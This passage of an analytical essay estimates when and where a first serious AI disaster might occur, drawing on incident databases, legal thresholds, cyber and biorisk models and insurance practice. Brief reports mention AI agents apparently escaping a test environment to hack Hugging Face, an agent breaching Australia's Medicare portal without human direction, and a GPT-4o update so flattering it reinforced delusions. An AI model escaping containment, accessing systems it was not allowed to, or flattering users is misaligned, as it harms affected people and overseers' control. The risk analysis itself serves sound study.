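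Fraud is not the most common category in every dataset. *RiskNet* (2026), which also draws on news reports, puts unreliable or incapable systems first, with 20% of incidents. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm come second with 18%, and fraud accounts for 12%. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that 42% were system failures. The domain that appears to harm people most often therefore depends partly on who collected the news and which companies they followed.

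### Which harms reach the higher ratings

High ratings are rare. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the tracker's 1,498 incidents are rated 1, and only ten are rated 5. A 2018 accident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and sent 24 workers to hospital is rated 2 for physical harm.

Giudici and colleagues break severity down by type of harm rather than domain. Their score rises as more incidents receive high ratings. For direct harm, malicious content scores highest, at 0.359, followed by civil rights, privacy and financial loss, all between 0.30 and 0.32. Physical harm scores 0.273. Infrastructure, where Geoffrey Hinton expects the first disaster, scores 0.251, almost the same as environmental damage at 0.250. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage, so a score near 0.25 means serious harm is almost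 absent from the record.

The main result from Giudici and colleagues is a ranking of types of harm by "concentration", an index that is high when nearly all the incidents share one severity level, even if it is the lowest. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms rank highest, and the researchers suggest that these may deserve a closer look when governments or companies set priorities. Environmental damage comes first because almost every incident did a negligible amount of it. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high value does not mean greater severity, so their ranking is not evidence that infrastructure disasters are close.

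The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that incidents causing moderate or severe harm in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, and that malicious actors caused a growing share of them over five years. An incident can qualify by damaging privacy, rights and public debate without killing anyone or costing $100 million, so these findings do not show that fraud is the most likely source of a disaster measured in deaths or money. The tracker's written findings also do not include a complete ranking of domains by severe incidents.

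*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of self-driving vehicle incidents were rated negligible or minor, three were "substantial" and none were "severe". The fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018 were not rated "severe", which is correct on a scale that reserves that rating (level 4) for mass casualties. But three incidents above "minor" are far too few to estimate a tail exponent, α.

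The ten top ratings for financial harm also need checking. In the experts' survey, level 4 ends at $10 billion. If the tracker's top rating meant a loss above that, the ten incidents would have cost more than $100 billion in total. That is hard to believe unless the model counted falls in share prices. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after its Bard chatbot got a fact wrong in an advertisement. Most definitions of a disaster would exclude that kind of loss.

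A small error rate distorts a count most when true cases are rare. Suppose 15 of the 1,498 incidents were truly severe, and the model wrongly rated 1% of the others as severe. That would add about 15 more, so about half of the incidents rated severe would be mistakes. Anyone estimating the frequency of severe incidents should therefore read each one the model rated severe, which is feasible because there are so few.

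### How reporting distorts the record

Journalists are more likely to cover dramatic events, which can make a tail look heavier than it is. Suppose losses from software failures have a true α of 1.5, and each tenfold increase in the loss doubles the chance that a journalist writes about it. The reported losses would have an α of about 1.2. In the earlier three-domain example, that difference was enough to put software failures ahead of cyberattacks at $1 billion. A forecaster who fitted a curve to press reports could therefore name the wrong domain, even if the figure for every reported loss were accurate.

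Duplicate entries may exaggerate the tail further. The OECD's monitor adds new articles to an event for four days. According to its methodology, later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Newspapers cover a fatal crash or a large theft for weeks but usually mention a small scam once, so the worst events are the most likely to appear several times.

Company secrecy has the opposite effect, probably causing the databases to undercount moderate losses inside companies. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or less than 2%, in their securities filings. A business that loses $20 million because an AI agent corrupted its accounts has good reasons to keep quiet, whereas the public can see a robotaxi drive into floodwater. The databases therefore probably underestimate the frequency of software failures compared with vehicle accidents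 and deepfakes.

Editors' choices also affect the counts. Atherton noticed several manipulated videos before an election in Kosovo and searched older local coverage for more, so 14 of the 25 entries on political influence in the May to July batch concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Large American companies receive similar extra attention. Five of them account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings. Booth notes that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer.

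These biases affect comparisons between domains more than they affect the broad finding that most recorded incidents are small. Journalists might miss a $5 million loss, but a single accident that killed 50 people would be hard to miss, though they could still overlook AI's part in it.

### Whether incidents are becoming rarer and larger

The number of incidents could be growing simply because AI use is growing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report for insurers, therefore compares an index of incidents with an index of use from 2023 to 2025. The comparison was meant to provide an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven.

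The incident index averages four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- lawsuits over such systems
- OpenAI's figures for complaints, content removals and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of child abuse material

The usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Trout and colleagues divided each series by its 2023 value, where they had one, and averaged the results, counting business spending twice to balance the consumer figures.

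By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level, while the usage index had risen to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. When Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio leaving out each series in turn, it still fell, to between 11% and 31%. When they left out two series at a time, it fell in 35 of the 36 combinations. In the remaining combination, the incident index contained only the two companies' own figures, which had little data for 2023.

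This is reasonable evidence that use has grown faster than reported incidents, but weaker evidence that AI has become safer. The index mixes actual harm with attempts the companies blocked and allegations no court has tested. It covers only three years, and Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists report a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine. Their only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions grew by a factor of 5.1 and messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8, so moderation actions per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection could have increased the number of moderation actions, in which case the true improvement was larger.

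A forecast of the first disaster depends on the number of incidents per year, which increased. If the index is right and the distribution of severity stayed the same, events above any threshold became almost four times as frequent between 2023 and 2025. Even if each use of a technology becomes much safer, the first disaster can come sooner if the number of uses grows enough.

Trout and colleagues also think that the largest losses are growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline a few hundred dollars. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots could each settle for millions. Trout and colleagues add that Anthropic's Mythos models can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating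 system, which could make a single attack far more costly.

The largest loss on record should grow even if the tail does not change, because more incidents mean more chances of an extreme one. In a power law, the largest loss grows roughly as the number of incidents to the power of 1/α. With 3.77 times as many incidents, it would be 2.4 times as large if α were 1.5, and 5.2 times as large if α were 0.8. The rise from Air Canada to the solar company is far steeper than that, but Air Canada is a misleading starting point because the American property company Zillow had already had a much larger loss in 2021. Zillow closed its home-buying business after its pricing models led it to pay too much, and it wrote $304 million off the value of its houses in a single quarter. Its models were not the general-purpose systems that Trout and colleagues study, so their claim may hold for chatbots and agents,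 but the examples do not show that the tail has become heavier for AI as a whole.

The argument from new abilities is more convincing. A model that can break into well-protected systems makes some very large losses possible for the first time, and counts of past incidents would not show this. If incidents became 3.8 times as frequent and α fell from 1.5 to 1.2, losses above $1 billion would become about 30 times as frequent. Most of that increase would come from the change in α, which the incident index cannot measure.

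### Deaths involving vehicles, aircraft and chatbots

Automated driving passed a threshold of one death years ago. A Tesla driver died in Florida in May 2016 while the car's Autopilot system was steering. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software detected her more than five seconds before the collision but did not correctly predict her path. Investigators mainly blamed the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. If the EU AI Act had applied at the time, the Uber crash would probably have counted as a serious incident, because the Act's definition covers indirect causes. Neither crash comes close to the thresholds of 50 deaths or more.

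The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes do pass these thresholds, if they count as AI incidents at all. The tracker includes them and gives them a 4 for direct physical harm. In October 2018, a faulty sensor led the flight-control software on a Lion Air flight to push the nose down repeatedly, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, the same software contributed to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157. The crashes and the long grounding of the fleet cost Boeing around $20 billion.

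The Lion Air crash killed enough people and cost enough to count as a serious disaster under several definitions. But the software followed fixed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. The EU AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, SB 53 covers only frontier models, and Manifold's question excludes ordinary software bugs. A forecaster who counts all automated control as AI should conclude that the first serious AI disaster happened in aviation in 2018. Most people who predict an AI disaster place it in the future, so they must mean something else.

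Another entry has a much larger death toll but a weaker causal link. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones underestimated the first of two huge earthquakes in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people. If timely warnings would have saved even one victim in a thousand, the failure led to at least 50 deaths. Nobody can establish how many people the warnings would have saved, because many victims were asleep and would have had only seconds to leave. The earthquakes would have been a catastrophe even without the alert system, so few people would call this an AI disaster.

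Chatbot incidents differ in that there are many cases with few deaths in each. Atherton's batch contains 11 entries on chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. They include the suicide of a web developer in Montreal after conversations with ChatGPT, a killing in Maine by a man whose delusions reportedly involved the chatbot, and the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died. The Florida shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. That allegation concerns help with planning rather than persuasion, so Sean Goedecke's doubt that a chatbot could persuade anyone to become a mass shooter does not apply to it.

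Under the EU's one-death definition, any of these deaths could qualify if the chatbot contributed to it. None comes close to SB 53's threshold for a single incident. Even if all deaths linked to the same product counted together, reaching the threshold would take many more proven cases. Trout and colleagues cite a report of the eighth wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI. If all eight succeeded and each involved one death, the total would be about a sixth of 50.

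The true number could be much higher, since a family may never look at the conversations and most cases never reach a court. But chatbots have so many users that some would die by suicide whether or not they had used one. To show that a product had caused 50 deaths, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who did not use it, rather than only count cases.

### The Medicare breach and the Binance theft

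Incidents involving AI agents are more recent. AI Incident Database (2026) noted a pronounced cluster of them in its roundup for February to April, and Atherton lists 11 more entries on agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The OECD's monitor describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

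The breach resembles the behaviour that SB 53 describes, because an AI system appears to have carried out a cyberattack without a person directing it. But nobody is known to have died, and the effects, which the prime minister described as minor, would fall far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The survey's severity scale counts a privacy breach as severe when it affects more than a million people, and a breach that large would be hard to describe as minor. The breach would carry much weight only under a definition based on political effect, because it led the Australian government to plan tighter rules, whereas many incidents that killed people have led to little change.

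Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). The size of the theft is beyond dispute, but AI's role in it is open to question. A Futurism report from the same month says Binance's own investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

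Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element. He thinks the other steps needed no AI. An earlier theft from another exchange, Bybit, supports his view that such attacks do not depend on AI. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit by tampering with the software that its staff used to approve transfers. But the Bybit theft does not show that the Binance hackers could have stolen $6.3 billion without hijacking the tool. If the tool gave them access that they could not have gained otherwise, the theft depended on it, even though most of the plan was conventional.

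Whether the Binance case counts therefore depends on the definition. The loss was several times SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and the law counts the loss of intangible property. But the law also requires that a frontier model behaved in one of three listed ways, for example by committing, without meaningful human oversight, what would be theft if a person did it. A tool that hackers directed at every step would not meet that requirement. The theft would probably not count under Manifold's rules either, because the hackers seem to have used AI only as a tool.

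The smaller Metaculus question is harder to apply because it requires an AI malfunction. A company tool that helped thieves behaved very unexpectedly from Binance's point of view, but it did what the hackers wanted. This ambiguity doesn't matter for the LEAP survey with a theft of this size, because the survey's financial threshold is about 16 times the amount stolen.

The theft also shows why the rule for classifying mixed events matters. Forecasters who classify events by the attacker's intention would call it a cyberattack, but those who go by what failed might call it a software failure, because a company's own AI tool let the attackers in.

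### Military strikes with reported AI targeting

Atherton's list includes a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school on 28 February 2026. The entry describes the targeting system as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated, and Atherton lists it under a heading that includes military targeting allegations. This is not enough evidence to attribute the deaths to AI. An investigator would need to know whether the system selected the school, whether it relied on outdated information, and whether an officer checked the target first. SB 53 would exclude the strike if it was a lawful activity of the federal government. Under Manifold's rules, the strike could count only if AI had made the decision and the operators had not intended the result.

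### Whether the first serious disaster has already happened

The answer depends on both the threshold and how much AI has to contribute.

| Definition | Has an event qualified? | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: one death | Yes in substance, by 2018 | Road vehicles |
| MIT FutureTech, severe: about 100 deaths or $100 million | Yes, if a loss spread over many purchases counts as one event | Software operations (Zillow, 2021) |
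| SB 53 and RAISE Act: more than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Not shown | Binance meets the sum, but perhaps not the conditions on AI behaviour |
| Metaculus, smaller question: 100 deaths or $1 billion | Disputed | Cyberattacks, if the hijacked tool counts as a malfunction |
| Manifold: 100 lives or $1 billion | Probably not | None |
| LEAP: 50 deaths or $100 billion | Not shown | None |
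| OpenAI, severe harm: thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | None |

At the lowest thresholds, the first disaster has already happened and came from ordinary products and business software. At $1 billion, the best candidate is a cyberattack, and whether it counts depends on facts about a single hijacked tool. If AI only had to play some part in a $1 billion loss, Binance would be a strong candidate for the first AI disaster. At the 50-death threshold, no case has both enough deaths and a well-documented role for modern AI.

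The absence of a qualifying event is weak evidence about the rate. The public has used modern chatbots for about four years. If chatbots and similar systems caused events with 50 deaths at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−4r). At a rate of 0.75 a year, that chance is 5%. Four years without such an event are therefore just about compatible with an average wait of 16 months, but also with a wait of centuries.

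The same calculation applies to biological misuse. The OECD's monitor reports that Anthropic blocked attempts to use its models for biological weapons research, but these attempts provide no death toll from which to estimate severity. At a threshold of 50 deaths, the incident record does not show whether the next event is more likely to involve a chatbot, a power grid or a pathogen.

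## Risk models and insurance for AI harms with little or no record

No AI-enabled epidemic has ever happened, so forecasters have no past death tolls to fit a curve to. They can still estimate a rate by dividing such an event into steps that have happened separately, or that experts can judge one at a time. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 used this method, combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to estimate the chance of accidents far worse than any American power plant had suffered.

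For deliberate attacks, the usual formula has four factors:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × average harm per success

The first three factors multiply to give the frequency, λ. If five groups each make one attempt every ten years and 1% of attempts succeed, λ is 5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.005 successes a year, or one every 200 years. An analyst can calculate this even if nobody has succeeded yet. To forecast the first disaster, the analyst has to multiply λ by S(u), the share of successes that reach the threshold u, instead of by the average harm.

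### A model of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks. Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack, from an amateur's email fraud to a leading state's sabotage of an electricity supplier. The team preferred to model attacks that were already common.

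Murray and colleagues' most detailed example is ransomware attacks on companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. They start with about 700 criminal groups and exclude those that are the wrong size, pursue other victims or use other methods. This leaves about ten groups, with a range from 1 to 40 under different assumptions. A group of ten people would have time for about 150 attempts a year, while the estimate based on past attacks is 350. They settle on 200 per group, with a range from 75 to 500. Multiplying the central estimates gives 2,000 attempts a year before any help from AI.

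An attack succeeds only if every step in it does, so the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n − 1)

Modest help at each step can therefore have a large effect. In an attack with ten steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance from 11% to 35%.

To estimate how much AI would change each factor, Murray and colleagues used two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chances of success and the damage if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons and then answered again. A computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges,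 multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. Each draw uses only one expert, so the results properly include some very high totals from anyone who is pessimistic about every factor.

The nine experts worked only on the ransomware example. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five invented experts. On the ransomware example, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts expected an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the model's estimate.

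With the AI systems of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by leading states, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than in the baseline. No single factor explained most of the change. Expected harm was higher still if attackers had an AI system that could solve even the hardest problems in two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The best systems at the time solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Anthropic's more capable Mythos models came later, so the higher estimates are probably a better guide to the present.

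Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also poorly suited to predicting the first disaster, because they measure expected economic loss per year, which combines many small attacks with a few large ones. In the ransomware example, criminals seek about $100,000 from each victim, and a company with a revenue of $50 million is very unlikely to lose $1 billion, however often criminals attack companies like it. In the scenario for a large electricity supplier, the attacker is a state that wants to cause billions of dollars of direct losses. At a threshold of $1 billion, that scenario could matter more than all the ransomware attacks on small companies, even if it contributed less to the yearly total.

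The method also does not explicitly model extreme losses. Murray and colleagues give each uncertain quantity a probability distribution with a fixed upper limit, and they ask experts about average damage, not the worst cases. They acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, that people find it hard to judge extreme events intuitively, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount. They also leave out defenders' responses and entirely new kinds of attack.

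*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the method, separates the number of actors from the number of attempts each makes. This is because AI could bring in new attackers or make existing ones more active, and these changes call for different defences. A reader objects in a comment that multiplying such factors may reveal less than asking experts directly about the outcome, and that nuclear models are different because the modelling contributes much more to the estimate. The objection is strong when every factor is a guess. If each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors were independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine, or by a factor of 81 if all four errors went the same way.

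Because the factors are separate, critics can still find the source of a disagreement, and they can check some factors against police records or insurance claims. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats SaferAI's approach as one of two main methods in a field with few publications. The other uses networks of linked probabilities to set limits on acceptable risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes SaferAI's method in full, also says that quantitative modelling for AI is still at an early stage.

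*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research centre GovAI, comes closer to a forecast of the first disaster because it estimates the chance of passing a stated threshold. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In 2025, before the release of Mythos, GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters for the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. When they assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers work at an elite level, their median answer roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

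Tripling the rate of events in one domain can change the expected date of the first disaster much more than it changes the domain likely to cause it. In the earlier three-domain example, cyberattacks have a 92% chance of causing the first $10 billion event. Tripling their rate raises that chance to 97% and cuts the average wait for a $10 billion event in any domain from 73 years to 26.

### Expert estimates of AI-enabled epidemics

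For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if language models had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

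These yearly rates mean one such epidemic every 330 years or every 66 years. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had matched the virologists on that test by the time the study appeared, so the higher rate is more relevant unless safeguards stop attackers from using the models' abilities.

Not every epidemic in these estimates would be an AI disaster. "Human-caused" could include a laboratory accident, and the 0.3% baseline does not depend on the new abilities. The extra 1.2 percentage points, or one epidemic every 83 years, are a better estimate of AI's contribution. If an epidemic happened under these conditions, there would be about an 80% chance that it would not have happened without the new abilities. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another, and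 the median expert may not be the same person in both cases.

A rough estimate can be enough to rank two risks whose likelihoods are far apart. Clauset and Woodard's power law for ordinary terrorism implies an attack that kills 100,000 people about once every 16,000 years. Even if the experts had overestimated AI's contribution to epidemics a hundredfold, it would still be the larger danger at that threshold. The comparison doesn't cover wars or a long failure of essential services, which could also kill 100,000 people.

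The estimate also affects forecasts for lower thresholds. At $10 million per death, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs $1 trillion. Biological misuse in the three-domain example passes $1 trillion about once every 6,300 years, and the experts' figure is about 76 times that rate. Because any event that passes $1 trillion also passes $1 billion, the experts' figure would give biological misuse at least an 11% chance of causing the first $1 billion disaster, compared with 1% in the original example. Cyberattacks would still be the most likely cause.

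The estimate is weak because the experts have never had feedback on forecasts of this kind. Someone who forecasts rain every day soon learns how often it rains after a 10% forecast, but a biologist who puts the chance of a rare epidemic at 0.3% could wait a lifetime and still not know whether 0.03% or 3% would have been more accurate.

### Adding imagined disasters to the record

An estimate can also be too low because nobody thought of the event at all. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. A domain's exceedance rate is the sum of all three:

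r(u) = r(observed) + r(imagined) + r(unimagined)

Forecasters who rely only on history count the first term and treat the others as zero. In Carpenter and colleagues' process, writers draft scenarios for underwriters to assess and revise them after each round. Each round moves some events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. The estimate always omits some part of the rate, so it tends to be too low if the underwriters judge the known scenarios correctly.

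The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. Its request for 2024 described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, time and wind direction. Insurers had to estimate property damage, business interruption costs and medical claims from workers in the area. They could do so without any record of such an attack because they knew which buildings and employers they insured.

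Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters. People who have spent weeks on a vivid story may come to think it likely, whereas an underwriter can point out how many separate things have to go wrong. Adding detail to a scenario should lower its estimated probability, because a blackout caused by one particular fault on a winter night is less likely than a blackout of any kind. Separating the two roles helps against exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

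The underwriters must still avoid adding the rates of two scenarios that describe the same event, such as a cyberattack that stops trading by cutting off electricity. AI scenarios are also harder to price than a bombing in Atlanta, because insurers have no record of which companies use which AI systems and for what.

Scenarios also go out of date. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which researchers role-played planning a biological attack and found that a language model made little difference. They ask whether the same teams would reach the same result later. The experts' fivefold increase for more capable models, a year later, is a good reason to repeat such exercises often.

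### Sudden shifts and heavy tails

A long record of small incidents could also mislead forecasters if an AI system behaved safely up to a certain point and then changed abruptly. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models this with a quantity c, which could be computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system. The system stays in a safe state, doing little or no damage, until c passes a critical value c₀. The safe state then disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one. Perrier argues that the damage can then have a Pareto-like tail.

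Whether it does depends on how damage changes beyond c₀. Perrier considers a case in which damage grows without limit as c gets closer to c₀ from above, for example as

damage = (c − c₀)^(−k)

Damage then exceeds u only when c is within u^(−1/k) of the critical value. If c varies smoothly, the chance of this is proportional to u^(−1/k), a power law with a tail exponent α of 1/k. When k is 2, α is 0.5, and the tail is as heavy as those of recorded cyber losses. The tail is heavy even though c never takes an extreme value. But this case implies that a system barely past the critical value does more damage than one far past it, which is hard to believe of most accidents.

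Perrier also considers damage that grows as c moves further past c₀. In his main example, the distance between the harmful state and the safe one grows as the square root of c − c₀. If damage grows as the square of that distance, it is proportional to c − c₀. The damage then has a heavy tail only if c does, and the sudden jump does not make the tail heavier. So the argument shows that abrupt changes could produce heavy-tailed damage, but not that they generally would.

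Perrier uses no data, and nobody has identified a quantity in real AI systems that corresponds to c. If one exists, measuring how close a system is to the critical value would be more useful than counting its past failures.

### How small failures become one large event

Large losses can also arise through accumulation, when one event causes many small losses at once. Suppose a million companies each use an AI agent to handle payments, and each failure costs $2,000. If 1% of the agents fail each year for unrelated reasons, the total is $20 million a year, but no single event costs more than $2,000. The number of these unrelated failures could grow a hundredfold without producing a $1 billion disaster. But if one faulty update makes all million agents fail on the same day, the loss is $2 billion.

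This happened with ordinary software in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, a company that models such outages, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion, and Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions for the whole United States. A loss of $20 billion would be about $2,400 per crashed computer, close to the cost per failure in the example.

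A fault in an ordinary data file caused the outage, so it was not an AI disaster, but it shows that an accident can cause more than $1 billion in losses without an attacker, physical destruction or a large loss at most of the places it affects. In the three-domain example, adding one shared failure of at least $1 billion every 20 years to the existing software failures would raise the chance that software causes the first $1 billion disaster from 16% to 45%.

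The supply of AI models is concentrated enough to make such failures possible. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If they had equal shares, a fault at one of them would reach about 27% of users. In the example, that would affect 267,000 agents and cause a loss of $533 million. A $1 billion loss would require either at least $3,750 in losses per agent or a fault that affected more than one supplier.

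A complete failure is less likely because each supplier has several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another supplier. Frequent updates also remove old flaws quickly. But a backup helps less when a model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers than when it stops working, because the company may not notice that it needs to switch.

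OpenAI had a mild case of this in 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model so flattering that it sometimes reinforced users' delusions. The company reversed the update about a week later. A faulty update could, in principle, also cause enough deaths to cross a disaster threshold. If it led to one extra death for every 10 million users of a chatbot with 500 million users, 50 people would die.

Losses can accumulate even without a shared supplier. Trout and colleagues point out that one court ruling could make thousands of companies liable at once, and that a single malicious message could spread among agents that use the same communication system. Agents from different companies could also react to one another, as trading programs do in a flash crash. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

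### What insurers' decisions reveal

Although insurers have money at stake, their current exposure to AI is weak evidence of which AI disasters they expect, because most of it is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market thought that their customers managed AI risks adequately, but in another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

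Insurers have begun to exclude these risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard clause to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have filed their own versions. Others sell dedicated AI cover, with limits of up to $50 million. Even these policies may exclude failures of the underlying model at its supplier, the failures most likely to cause a very large loss.

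An insurer can exclude AI harms even if it thinks a disaster is unlikely, because many claims could arrive at once. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $10 million each. If each customer has an independent 1% chance of a full claim every year, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and it would pay at least twice that amount less than once every 200 years. If all the claims instead depend on one model with a 1% chance of failing each year, the expected payment is still $100 million, but about once a century the insurer would owe $10 billion. It could reasonably refuse to sell these policies even if it thought the chance of failure was well below 1%.

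Policy limits are equally hard to interpret. A $50 million limit shows how much the insurer is willing to lose on one policy, not how large it thinks the damage could be. An old policy that doesn't mention AI is even less informative, because the insurer may never have considered AI. Prices would be more useful. If a company pays $1 million a year for insurance that pays $50 million after a disaster, the insurer probably puts the chance of that disaster below 2% a year, because the price also has to cover its costs and profit.

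Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to handle catastrophes that cost in the low tens of billions of dollars, but to offer almost no cover above $50 billion. They propose catastrophe bonds, government support and a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI companies. Investors in a catastrophe bond receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the bond's price would give a public estimate of the risk. That estimate would be limited because investors would know much less about the danger than the AI companies do.

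Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for a company that develops AI insurance and safety standards. His commercial interest in the market's growth is a reason for caution about the prediction that cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030. The exclusions are easier to trust because insurers have published them.

Insurers can also increase a disaster's economic cost by withdrawing coverage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many stopped covering terrorism, which delayed construction projects and grounded aircraft until governments intervened. According to Trout and colleagues, the lives and property lost were worth about $56 billion in today's money, but the total economic cost was about $150 billion, mostly because of public fear. The attacks would therefore meet the LEAP survey's $100 billion criterion only if indirect costs were counted. Forecasters who use a high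 financial threshold have to state whether they include those costs.

### How early nuclear estimates fared

Nuclear power provides a rare test of risk estimates made before there was much of an accident record. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a 1981 study which found that insurers put the chance of a serious accident at roughly one in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The *Reactor Safety Study* (the Rasmussen Report) had put it at one in 20,000, which is 50 times lower. A 1992 review of the accident record concluded that the insurers had been more accurate.

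The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 shows why. By then, American power reactors had operated for roughly 500 reactor-years. The chance of at least one serious accident in that time was about 70% at the insurers' rate and 2.5% at the government study's rate. The accident began with a fairly ordinary fault, which became serious because operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. Analysts who combine the failure rates of separate parts can easily miss a sequence like this, which leaves its probability out of their total.

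The comparison is less favourable to the insurers for the most severe accidents. The world's power reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had a severe meltdown, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, a tenth of the insurers' rate and five times the government study's. The rate is lower than the insurers' partly because reactors became safer after 1979. Insurers also pay for serious accidents short of a severe meltdown, so their higher rate may have been right for a lower threshold.

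*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* argues for estimating nuclear risk from the accident record itself, partly because this is more independent of the industry's interests. Nuclear insurers had the further advantage of sending engineers to inspect each reactor. Most insurers that now cover AI agents through old policies have not inspected the agents. A reactor also changes little from year to year, whereas an AI supplier may replace its model several times during one policy. Nuclear insurers never had to price the worst accidents in full. In the United States, private insurers now cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry shares roughly the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that.

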